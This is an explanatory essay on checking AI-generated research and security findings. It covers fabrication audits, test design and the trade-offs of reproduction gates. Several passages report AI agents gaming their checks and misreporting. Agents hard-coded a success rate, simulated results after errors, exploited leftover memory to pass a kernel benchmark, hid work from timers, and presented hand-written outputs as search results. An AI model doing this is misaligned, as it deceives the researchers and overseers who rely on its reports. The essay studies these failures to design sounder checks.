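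Because of the order of the verdicts, the table leaves out other mismatches that a rerun would expose. If the code uses the wrong formula and also returns a different number from the one in the paper, FabScore records only an experiment fabrication.

Adding the 177 conflicts with saved results to the 21 gives 198, or 13% of all fabrications. Adding the 107 cases with bugs or missing parts gives 305, or 21%, though some of those programs would run without trouble, and a crash does not prove a claim false. The four causes marked "usually not" account for 1,091 fabrications, or 74%. In these cases the code does the wrong thing and will usually do it again when rerun. These estimates are rough because a paper may also misreport the output of faulty code, but they suggest that rerunning alone would miss most of the fabrications that FabScore found. DeepScientist's papers fit this pattern. In the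 audit by Meng and colleagues, nearly all their scores reproduced, but most of the papers described the wrong method.

### A success rate written into the script

Submission 220 to Agents4Science shows how a rerun can fail to catch a hard-coded result. Its results table gives a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5 for a method called BiCA. The paper defines this rate as the share of episodes (separate attempts at a task) that reach the goal within a limited number of steps. To measure it, the evaluation script would have to run the method on many episodes and count the successes.

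The script instead contains a fixed success rate of 0.85 and adds random noise to it. The output looks like a set of measurements, with an average and some variation, but no episode affects it.

If the script fixes the random seed, which determines the noise, a rerun will return exactly the same figures. Without a fixed seed, they will still be close. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and the script averages ten simulated scores. The average then typically varies by about 1.4 points:

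4.5 / √10 ≈ 1.4

About 95% of reruns of the fabricated experiment would give a result within three percentage points of 85%. A real experiment's results could easily vary more than this, because training can produce different results on another machine. A gate that only compared the numbers might therefore reject the real experiment and accept the fabricated one.

A negative control would probably reveal that the script's success rate is invented. If a validator replaced BiCA with a program that acts at random, a real success rate should fall sharply, but the script would still output about 85%. Reading the code is quicker here because the fixed value is easy to see. The control would be more useful if the invented number were hard to find in a large program.

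The 524 leaves out some hard-coded results because FabScore classified them as data fabrication. Submission 307, for example, claimed that its method beat older ones by 15% to 30% on real datasets, but the scores were typed into the code, next to a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration. Because the paper had claimed to use real data, FabScore labeled this data fabrication, which comes first in its order of categories.

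### What AI reviewers missed

The Agents4Science papers had also been through AI review, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues could check whether the reviews had caught the same fabrications. FabScore had found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of the conference's papers, and the AI reviews flagged 142 of them, or 13.8%. The reviews did best on data fabrications, flagging about half, and worst on experiment fabrications, flagging 10%.

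Most of the reviews that did flag a fabrication had found a contradiction within the paper, such as a table that disagreed with the abstract. Only about two of 49 had compared the text with code. A reviewer who looks only for contradictions within the paper would miss an invented success rate that is reported consistently throughout.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because a fabrication counted as flagged only if the review mentioned and criticized that particular claim. A reviewer who dismissed a whole experiment as implausible might get no credit for flagging the dozens of numbers in its tables.

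Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and Codex's 4.93, even though mismatches were about six times as common in Claude Code's papers. When the reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, they rated Codex's results more reliable.

### How far to trust the 98.6%

Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that FabScore is right 98.6% of the time when it calls a claim fabricated. To measure this, they picked 30 papers at random and asked six people with experience in AI research to check the claims FabScore had called fabricated. Two reviewers assessed each claim separately and then agreed on a verdict, and 142 of the 144 claims were confirmed as fabricated.

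If the 144 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for precision would be about 95% to 99.8%. They are not fully independent, because one hard-coded script can make a whole table of claims false. The reviewers also saw FabScore's verdict and explanation, which may have inclined them to agree. Even so, two errors in 144 is a strong result, and a person who sees a success rate fixed at 0.85 in a script has little reason to doubt that it was fabricated.

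The tool identified the type of fabrication less reliably, getting it right in 119 of the 142 confirmed cases. Its most common error, made in 18 cases, was to report a result fabrication where the reviewers saw a faulty experiment. It had detected that a log contradicted the paper but missed the deeper problem in the code. Correcting these errors would move more fabrications into the group that a rerun tends to miss.

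The larger uncertainty is how many fabrications FabScore missed. The reviewers looked only at claims it had flagged, because searching whole papers for every false number would have taken too long. So the 98.6% would be the same whether FabScore had found nearly all the fabrications or only half of them. If it had found half, the real share of fabricated claims would be about 42% instead of 21%.

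It seems to have missed many. Another checking agent found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers, nearly twice as many. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test with planted errors that suggests how an auditor can overlook a false number. A report said a classifier confused two rare classes 34% of the time, when the true rate was 43%. Only five of nine auditing agents noticed, because the correct value was in a notebook's output instead of the main results table. The 21.2% is therefore better read as a minimum for these papers.

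### From invented results to misplaced ones

Invented results were already a serious problem in early research agents. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate. The researchers found that the agent often ran into an error or a missing software package, then wrote code that simulated plausible results so that it could still deliver a complete report.

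Telling the agent not to fabricate results did not stop it. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling where chance should give about 0.5. A better simulation would have avoided that mistake. MLR-Agent comes from this project, and its papers in FabScore's sample seem to be either almost entirely fabricated or free of detected fabrications.

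Newer agents seem to do this much less. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the original authors had proposed. GPT-6 Astra then checked the integrity of each follow-up by comparing it with its code and logs. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed the check, and a paper could fail for several reasons.

| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
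|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for older methods are wrong | 15 |
| The paper presents hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

Only two papers had hard-coded results, both written by agents using open-weight models. In FabScore's older sample, hard-coded and simulated values were the most common cause of fabrication. Better models are one likely reason for the change, but the agents also worked under easier conditions. They had the original code and data, plenty of computing power and no time limit, so they had less reason to replace a failed experiment with a simulation. Their instructions also required every number to be traceable to a log.

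A paper failed the check if it broke a single rule, and some violations were small, such as reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. But passing every paper that met at least 90% of the rules would have raised the number of passes only from 21 to 31 out of 135. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's, while the other six agents had no passes. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge for all the papers, including its own. When a second model graded 30 of them, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30.

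In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numbers from 18 such papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the agent's files but belong to something else. In one paper, the score reported for the new method was the score of the older method it was supposed to beat. Another paper gave a figure of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but in the files that number appeared only as the duration of a step in seconds.

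A careless rerun would also miss these errors, because it would recreate the agent's result files and the reported number would be somewhere among them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only checks whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. To catch them, the validator has to compare each number only with the output it supposedly came from, so the evidence package has to state which run and which measurement that is.

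With such a list, a rerun could be more useful for these papers than for those in FabScore's sample, because so many of these papers contain numbers that contradict their own records. It would still miss most of the mismatches between paper and code, which are the most common problem.

Few papers come with a list like this, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to reconstruct the links between a paper's numbers and its result files. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed. But it could certify only about 23% of the results. Most of the numbers it left uncertified had proper support, so a failure to find the link is poor evidence of fabrication.

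## What makes a reproduction independent

Repeating a test of a claim is informative only if the second run could give a different result. The script with the hard-coded 85% success rate would have produced the same rate every time. To expose a mistake, a checker has to replace whatever caused it.

A checker can differ from the claimant in five ways. The evaluation script in the table is the program that runs a test and scores the result, so in a reproduction gate it contains the oracle.

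| What differs | What the checker does | Errors this can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Runs the same package on a clean machine | Missing files, leftover settings, results that depend on one computer | Mistakes in the code or the test |
| Code | Writes the method again from its description | Bugs, hard-coded results, steps missing from the description | Faulty data, a faulty description |
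| Evaluation script | Scores the original code with a separately written test | Loopholes and mistakes in the original test | Anything that neither test measures |
| Model | Has a different language model review or rebuild the work | Mistakes typical of one model | Mistakes that many models make |
| Institution | Has no stake in the result and chooses its own checks | Convenient choices of test, hopeful readings of the output | Mistakes in any code or test it reuses |

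A reproduction can be independent in one way but not in others. The firms that try to reproduce Anthropic's findings are separate institutions, but a firm that only ran Claude's proof of concept and trusted its success message would repeat any mistake in the script.

### A test that accepted leftover answers

In February 2025 Sakana AI, which helped develop The AI Scientist, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to rewrite common machine-learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

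Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups Sakana had measured in-house, and a Twitter user who looked at some of the kernels traced the problem to the test. Sakana then issued a correction, in which it said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the correction.

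*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such programs. The evaluation script first ran a trusted reference version of the operation, then the new kernel, and compared their outputs. The new kernel could receive the memory the reference had just used, with the correct answer still in it. If the operation should produce 1,000 numbers and the kernel computes only 500, the other 500 are already in memory, so the script finds 1,000 correct numbers and records a misleadingly short running time.

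Rerunning the script on a clean machine would not have helped, because the script would still have run the reference first and left the correct answer in memory. *Kevin* removed the flaw by running the new kernel before the reference. Rewriting the kernel from its description would have been a less direct way to find the problem, because a version that computed the answer itself would have been slower, but the slowdown might have been blamed on the new programmer.

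A flawed benchmark can inflate results. In Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported that their system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Cheating may not account for the whole drop, because the two averages cover different sets of tasks, but some kernels that passed KernelBench's check had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

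KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel that worked only for that size could pass. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values. This new evaluation script comes from the same company, but it is enough to catch a kernel that copies leftover answers.

A new script can also have gaps. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, describes agents that hid work from the timer or returned placeholders that computed the result only when the correctness check began. Others exploited the script's repeated timing of the same operation by storing an answer under a memory address and looking it up on the next round, so the benchmark now shifts the addresses by 256 bytes each time. It therefore makes sense to keep a separate test that the agent never practices on.

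### When checkers share their mistakes

Suppose two checkers each wrongly pass 10% of false claims, and a claim has to pass both. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get through:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If both checkers are fooled by exactly the same claims, the second one adds nothing and 10% get through. For cases in between, where r is the correlation between their errors, the share is:

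0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

The table applies this to 1,000 claims, 100 of them true, and assumes that the checkers pass every true claim.

| Check | False claims passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 53% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 9 | 92% |
| Two checkers, correlation of 0.5 | about 50 | 67% |
| Two checkers, identical errors | 90 | 53% |

The checkers' individual error rates are not enough to determine which row applies. One way to find out is to give both checkers 1,000 claims known to be false. About 10 should pass both if the checkers' errors are independent, and about 100 if their errors are identical.

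High correlations do occur. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines a checker's errors on groups of eight answers that a small language model gave to the same problem. The correlation within a group was 0.53, so for judging the checker's errors, eight answers were worth fewer than two independent ones:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

This correlation is between answers, and the table is about checkers, but the correlation is still a reason not to count repeated attempts at one task as separate tests. It was close to zero where the checker only had to ignore formatting differences, and mostly much higher where the checker had to interpret something like a fraction or a square root.

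Using a different model reduces shared errors, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when both were accurate. A second model from another company should therefore be a better checker than one from the same company, but the advantage may shrink as models improve.

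The evidence in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) looks more favorable. Three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether agents' work met lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, then two independent models that are each wrong a quarter of the time would overlap by about 14%, close to the observed figures. If each were wrong a tenth of the time, independent errors would overlap by only about 5%, and 20.6% would indicate substantial shared error.

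*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding more judges can even make matters worse. If each model has a 60% chance of accepting a misleading claim, a majority of three judges will accept it about 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75%, even if they judge separately. This happens because a larger panel more reliably reflects the typical judge's opinion, which is wrong in this case. Requiring all the judges to agree avoids this problem but rejects more true claims.

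### Two checking agents on the same papers

FabScore, the tool that compares the numbers in AI-written papers with their code, can run on different agents. Chen and colleagues ran it with Claude Code and with Codex on the same 30 papers, and people reviewed every claim that either agent flagged as fabricated.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 142 | 270 |
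| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Right type of fabrication, among confirmed claims | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Claude Code is the safer choice if a flag leads straight to an accusation, and Chen and colleagues chose it for their full study. But if the two agents divided the papers into claims the same way, Codex found at least 128 confirmed fabrications that Claude Code did not flag.

Most of Codex's mistakes were also less serious than its lower precision suggests. For 54 of its 67 unconfirmed flags, the reviewers thought there was too little evidence to decide, so Codex had flagged those claims too readily, but they were not necessarily sound. A journal could move claims that both agents flag to the front of the queue and have a person look at the rest. To know how far to trust the agents' agreement, the journal would first need to measure how often both flag the same sound claim.

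### Running the code and writing it again

Social science is a good place to test independent checking because many journals require authors to share their data and code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to use the original code to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some were led by ChatGPT. People on the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at the data and code themselves.

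| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Newer agents can run the code themselves, without people passing messages and files back and forth. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the original data and code. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, considerably more than earlier studies had reported for general-purpose agents.

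The 2024 experiment also shows that a rerun can succeed without exposing errors in the code. The organizers had chosen papers with coding errors they already knew about. On average, the teams missed about 85% of these errors, even though nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published numbers. The teams had plenty of expertise and no stake in the papers, but they were running the original code, and its errors had helped produce those numbers.

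In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents write new code for 48 economics and political science papers whose results human teams had already reproduced with the original code. For each paper, a language model extracted a description of the methods and a copy of each results table with the numbers removed. A separate agent received only these and the original data, and had to write a program that filled in the tables.

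The isolation was necessary because agents in early versions could see the published results and often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore also scanned the logs for forbidden files and websites, and checked whether the programs contained typed-in results. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle wording in the instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed a hypothesis, so hiding the expected result may also keep a checker from steering towards it.

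Across seven combinations of model and agent software, 78% to 91% of the new regression coefficients (the estimated sizes of effects) had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best combination, which used GPT-5.4, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. These figures leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce. Counting those as failures would lower the 91% to about 74%.

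The most common cause of a mismatch was a difference between the paper and its code, often a detail missing from the paper. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party membership, and an agent assumed that 100 meant Democrat when the right number was 200. Rerunning the original code could not have revealed this gap, because the code already contained the right number. But an agent running on GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, assigned these causes, so the finding that agents were less often to blame than papers deserves some caution.

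In machine learning, a full experiment may also be too large to repeat. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour, with a seventh of a graphics processor, to produce the figure from its own experiments. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

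The researchers then trained an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model that directs Codex, running on GPT-5.5, to write code. By the study's automated scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. It had trained only on the machine-learning tasks.

Some of the losing attempts show that newly written code can still have the answer built in. One paper had tested whether an agent could learn skills while exploring a game and then use them on new tasks. Claude skipped the learning and supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test tasks. In another case, the agent was supposed to discover an improved version of itself through a long search, but a competitor of Faraday wrote that version itself and presented it as the search's result. The resulting figure might resemble the original without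 being evidence for the paper's claim. These examples were hand-picked from the tasks where Faraday won by the most, so they do not show how often this happens.

Replica's scores have limited independence. The judge was Codex running on GPT-5.5, the same model that programmed for Faraday and competed against it, and Faraday learned from this judge's scores throughout its training. The judge's rankings agreed with those of human experts at 0.19, compared with 0.66 between two runs of the judge and 0.30 between two experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, which probably made agreement harder.

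### Can a model check its own work?

Dolan-Gavitt has suggested that models might one day check their own work on vulnerabilities. A fresh copy of a model can catch some errors. It has not spent hours on a wrong theory, and it can rerun a calculation or notice a contradiction. But it has the same training as the original, so it may accept the same wrong argument.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote each answer or seeing earlier conversations. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Starting a new conversation and hiding the author therefore did not make the check independent. The result may differ for software and experiments, where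 an agent can run a program to test its opinion.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to notice. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, which the checkers caught. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes, and the checkers missed a larger share of their errors.

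A checker can miss a larger share of false claims when the agent it checks improves. Suppose an agent makes 100 false claims, 80 with obvious mistakes and 20 with subtle ones, and a checker catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. The checker misses 10 of the 100, or 10%. A better agent doing the same work makes only 30 false claims, 10 with obvious mistakes and 20 with subtle ones. The checker still misses 10, but that is now 33% of the false claims. The error rate measured on the old agent would be far too low for the new one, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the model that produces the claims changes.

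Models can already be useful as a first filter. Lange and colleagues had three model-based checkers look for different kinds of mistakes in CUDA kernels before the kernels were run. The checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, which is not accurate enough for a final verdict but is enough to pick the four most promising of every eight kernels. The researchers then tested those four on a graphics processor. A model's mistake can waste a test or discard a good kernel, but it cannot make a faulty kernel pass, because the final test does not depend on a model's opinion.

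### What a failed reproduction shows

A checker can fail to reproduce a claim because the claim is false, the checker made a mistake, the instructions were incomplete, or chance affected the result. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to reproduce several results that they are confident were sound, and they do not treat any of its failures as evidence of fundamental problems in the original research.

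Kohler and colleagues' study gives an idea of how common such failures are. The original code produced the published results for every paper, yet even the best agent got the sign wrong for about 9% of the coefficients it estimated, and several others for about 15%. Suppose an agent gets the sign wrong for 15% of sound results and for half of unsound ones, and nine results in ten are sound. After a mismatch, the chance that the result is sound is still about 73%:

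(0.9 × 0.15) / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

Repeating the attempt helps separate bad luck from a real disagreement. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on 20 of the papers. More than 80% of the tables received nearly the same grade each time, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. When an agent's results vary that often, a single number that differs from the published one is weak evidence against a paper.

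It also helps to change one thing at a time, since the step at which the result disappears narrows down the cause.

| Step | If the result disappears here |
|---|---|
| Run the original code and test on a clean machine | The package is incomplete, the reported number is wrong, or the result depends on the machine or on chance |
| Keep the original code and use a separate test | The original test has a flaw, or the separate test does |
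| Write new code and use the separate test | The description is incomplete, the new code has a bug, or the original code does not do what the paper describes |

At the second step, the checker can validate the separate test by running it on something known to work. In the CUDA example, PyTorch's own version of the operation should pass. If it passes and Sakana's kernel fails, the fault is almost certainly in the kernel.

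A failure at the first step is usually the most damaging for the claimant, provided the run finishes and nothing in it is random. Even then, the mismatch proves only that the number is wrong for that code, not how the error arose. For example, only the system's records showed that The AI Scientist v2 had taken a score from a side experiment.

Before the third step, the checker needs to decide what counts as agreement. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code and Codex investigated whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with identical data. Over repeated runs, the agents used at least as wide a variety of methods as the human teams and reached conclusions broadly consistent with theirs. A checker that required one exact estimate would have recorded many failures among analysts who largely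 agreed on the answer.

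## Which true findings are lost, and what checking costs

A failed reproduction is often weak evidence against a claim, but a strict gate discards the claim anyway. Critics object to this loss and add that a gate only moves the bottleneck, because people still have to assess and fix whatever passes.

Dolan-Gavitt's two tests for file-reading flaws show how stricter checking can lose real findings. The looser test, a request that returns the server's password file, accepts some false claims because that file has the same location and format on most Linux servers. For example, an agent could write a fake password file into its request to a page that repeats whatever a visitor types, and the page would return it. The stricter test requires a script that fetches any file the validator names. An agent can't write one for that page, or for a real flaw that exposes only one folder or only files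 whose names end in ".log". Such a flaw is still serious if the exposed folder holds customers' invoices.

Dolan-Gavitt gives no error rates for either test. On a stranger's website, where every false report reduces the finder's credibility, the stricter test may be worth using despite the real findings it misses. An owner scanning their own software can avoid much of the trade-off by planting a canary in the exposed folder.

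### Claims that are hard to rerun

Some kinds of claim are likely to fail a rerun even when they are true.

| Kind of claim | Why a rerun may fail | What can still be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Access-rule flaw | The validator doesn't know who is entitled to what | Access by test users, once a person has written down the rule |
| Timing-dependent bug | The effect appears only when two operations overlap in a certain way | How often it appears over many runs |
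| Hardware fault | A simulation behaves differently from the chip, or the attack needs physical equipment | Whether the code contains the required protection |
| Expensive training run | The checker can't afford the computing time | The saved model's score, or a smaller experiment |
| Result from private data | The checker may not see the data | The code, if the data's owner agrees to run it |
| Laboratory result | No program produces the measurement | The analysis of the raw readings |

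Proofs of concept for access-rule flaws are scarce. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, searched 13 databases for proofs that match published CVE entries. They found one for 43.8% of code injection flaws but only 14.2% of incorrect authorization flaws and 13.3% of privilege management flaws. They point out that proofs for privilege management flaws depend on precise system settings and permissions, so a proof written for one system rarely works on another. Researchers may also be less interested in writing them.

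A sensible check for repeatability can reject real bugs that depend on timing. The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) resubmits each accepted proof a few times and rejects crashes that do not recur. Suppose a real bug crashes a program in one run out of ten. If three further runs must all crash, the bug passes only one time in 1,000 (0.1³). If the rule is instead at least one crash in 20 runs, it passes 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Controls then need many runs too. If a repair had no effect on this bug, the repaired version would still complete 20 runs without a crash 12% of the time, but it would complete 50 runs without one only 0.5% of the time.

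Some findings about hardware cannot be confirmed by any number of runs. Chips that protect a computer's startup need defenses against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip, such as with a voltage spike, to make it skip a security check. Mjolnir can report that the code lacks such a defense, but its tests run in software. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that a finding of this kind can therefore never receive a verified proof.

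Checkers can often test part of a research claim. Anyone with the saved classifier can measure its accuracy using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. This would reveal an incorrect accuracy figure, but not whether the new training schedule caused the improvement. Missing data can make a check impossible, and more than a quarter of the claims in FabScore's sample were unverifiable for various reasons.

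### What happened to 150 known vulnerabilities

Dang and colleagues also measured how often published proofs work. They drew a random sample of 150 CVEs with at least one proof and had two groups of security researchers try to reproduce all of them. The participants first used only what was in the published reports, then their own knowledge and tools. When the groups disagreed, they discussed the case and tried again.

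| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the published proof | 42 | 28.0% |
| Reproduced after the participants repaired or completed it | 76 | 50.7% |
| Not reproduced | 32 | 21.3% |

Most of these flaws were presumably real, although the CVE catalog contains some disputed entries. A gate that ran each proof exactly as published would have rejected up to 72% of these flaws. Most of the repairs supplied missing information. In 37 cases a language model worked out a detail such as the operating system, and in 27 the participants combined several reports on the same flaw. A model diagnosed an error in nine more cases and rewrote the attack for a current system in three.

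Of the 32 flaws that nobody could reproduce, 22 could not be reproduced because of the environment. Six of these were in closed-source software that the participants could not set up, and for eight the vulnerable version was no longer available. Of the other ten flaws, eight had incomplete reports and two could not be reproduced for unknown reasons.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a new finding by an agent. Some of the sampled flaws date from 2003, whereas an agent that has just triggered a flaw can hand over the whole environment while it is still intact. The published proofs also lacked much of what belongs in an evidence package. Of some 456,000 reports, only 58% included the steps for triggering the flaw, and 0.8% included a description of how to recognise success. Dang and colleagues' software searched only the text, so it would have missed a screenshot or video.

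Flaws were much easier to reproduce with scripts than with written instructions. Of the 83 flaws that code could trigger, 34 reproduced at the first attempt (41%, although the paper prints 51%) and only four never did. Of the 67 that a person had to trigger by hand, eight reproduced at the first attempt and 28 never did. Reproducing a flaw took an average of 3 hours with a script and 5.5 hours without one, not counting software setup.

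A gate can also lose a true finding when the attack succeeds but the oracle checks for the wrong sign. In a 20-case pilot for the audit of published proofs, Chen found three oracles that missed a real signal. One tested the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. The attack's code ran, but the oracle reported failure because it checked for a marker file that nothing had created. Many of the 20 runs broke down before producing any signal, so the share of real signals missed was higher than three in 20.

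### How often agents can reproduce a described flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the standard test of this skill, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable source code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

The best agents in the original experiments succeeded about 20% of the time, but that result is long out of date. A web page also titled *CyberGym* lists Anthropic's figures for its own models, which rise from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (November 2026) examines a set of results with a pass rate of 85.3%, which falls to 78.8% if the input must also trigger the described flaw. Eighty-nine of the accepted inputs had triggered something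 else, and there was too little evidence to decide about another ten. Models that anyone can download and run are weaker. The best of three specially trained ones reached 63.2% in *Feyospace-v1* (2026).

If findings were reported only after a strong agent had rebuilt each attack from its description, about one real flaw in five would still be lost. The true loss could be smaller, because an agent that found a flaw itself knows more than a short description contains. Some failures also come from faults in the benchmark, CyberGym. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst mentions descriptions that do not match the repair, and considers the difference between scores of 90% and 95% hard to interpret. On the other hand, access-rule flaws would be harder to reproduce than the flaws in CyberGym, which are all memory errors that a crash detector can recognise and that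 Google's fuzzing service had already triggered.

A gate that requires a full attack will probably reject more true findings. *ExploitGym* tests whether agents can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI's specialized model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their scores is only a rough guide to how many more true findings the higher standard would lose.

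Controls can also discard real findings. Wang and colleagues investigated inputs that still crashed the repaired version, which the benchmark counts as failures. Some of these inputs led them to 17 incomplete repairs and ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. The inputs had failed as evidence for the original claim, but a gate that deleted them would have lost these 27 discoveries. It would be better to send such cases to a person with a note that both the original and repaired versions crash.

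### Keeping a finding open

Mjolnir keeps a finding open when its proof fails, unless the attempt reveals something in the code that prevents the attack. If the test system can't exercise the flaw, the agent records this as a limitation of the test system and leaves the finding open as "unverified".

This rule helped on two of the projects that MacDonald and colleagues scanned, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed all 15 findings with a verified proof and three of the four without one. Dropping every unverified finding would have lost three of the 18 real findings to avoid one false report. Four unverified findings are too few to estimate how often such findings are real, but they show that the unverified group can be worth reading.

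Mjolnir lost more real bugs in review than in testing. Before it writes any proof, an agent reads each finding and rejects those that the code does not seem to support. In a trial on 34 known bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system found 18 and then wrongly dismissed eight of them, seven before attempting a proof. With Gemini 4 Argon, it found 19 and wrongly dismissed two. A count of the real bugs lost should therefore include findings rejected before the proof step.

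The label is most useful when it includes a reason, such as "needs a real chip", so that a maintainer knows what to try next. With only "failed", the maintainer has to work out whether the claim or the test was at fault.

### A thousand candidates, with and without a gate

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate findings, 100 of them real. A person takes two hours to assess each one and is always right. Two hours is near the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate for curl. The gate accepts 70 of the real flaws and 9 of the 900 false claims.

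A strict gate discards the other 921 candidates. A more careful gate separates the candidates there is good reason to reject from those it could not test. Suppose it could not test 150 candidates, 25 of which are real flaws, and puts them in an unverified queue for people to read. It rejects the remaining 771, including five real flaws.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Gate with an unverified queue |
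|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that people read | 1,000 | 79 | 229 |
| Human hours | 2,000 | 158 | 458 |
| Real flaws found | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Real flaws missed | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The strict gate saves 92% of the hours and loses 30% of the flaws. Reading the unverified queue takes another 300 hours and recovers 25 flaws. At 12 hours per flaw, that is much more than the 2.3 hours among the accepted candidates, but less than the 20 hours without a gate.

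The results in the first column also require 2,000 hours of review. A team with 500 hours and no gate could read a random 250 candidates and would find about 25 real flaws. It would find 70 with the strict gate and 95 with the unverified queue. A gate can therefore increase the number of real findings that an overloaded team sees, even if it loses many others.

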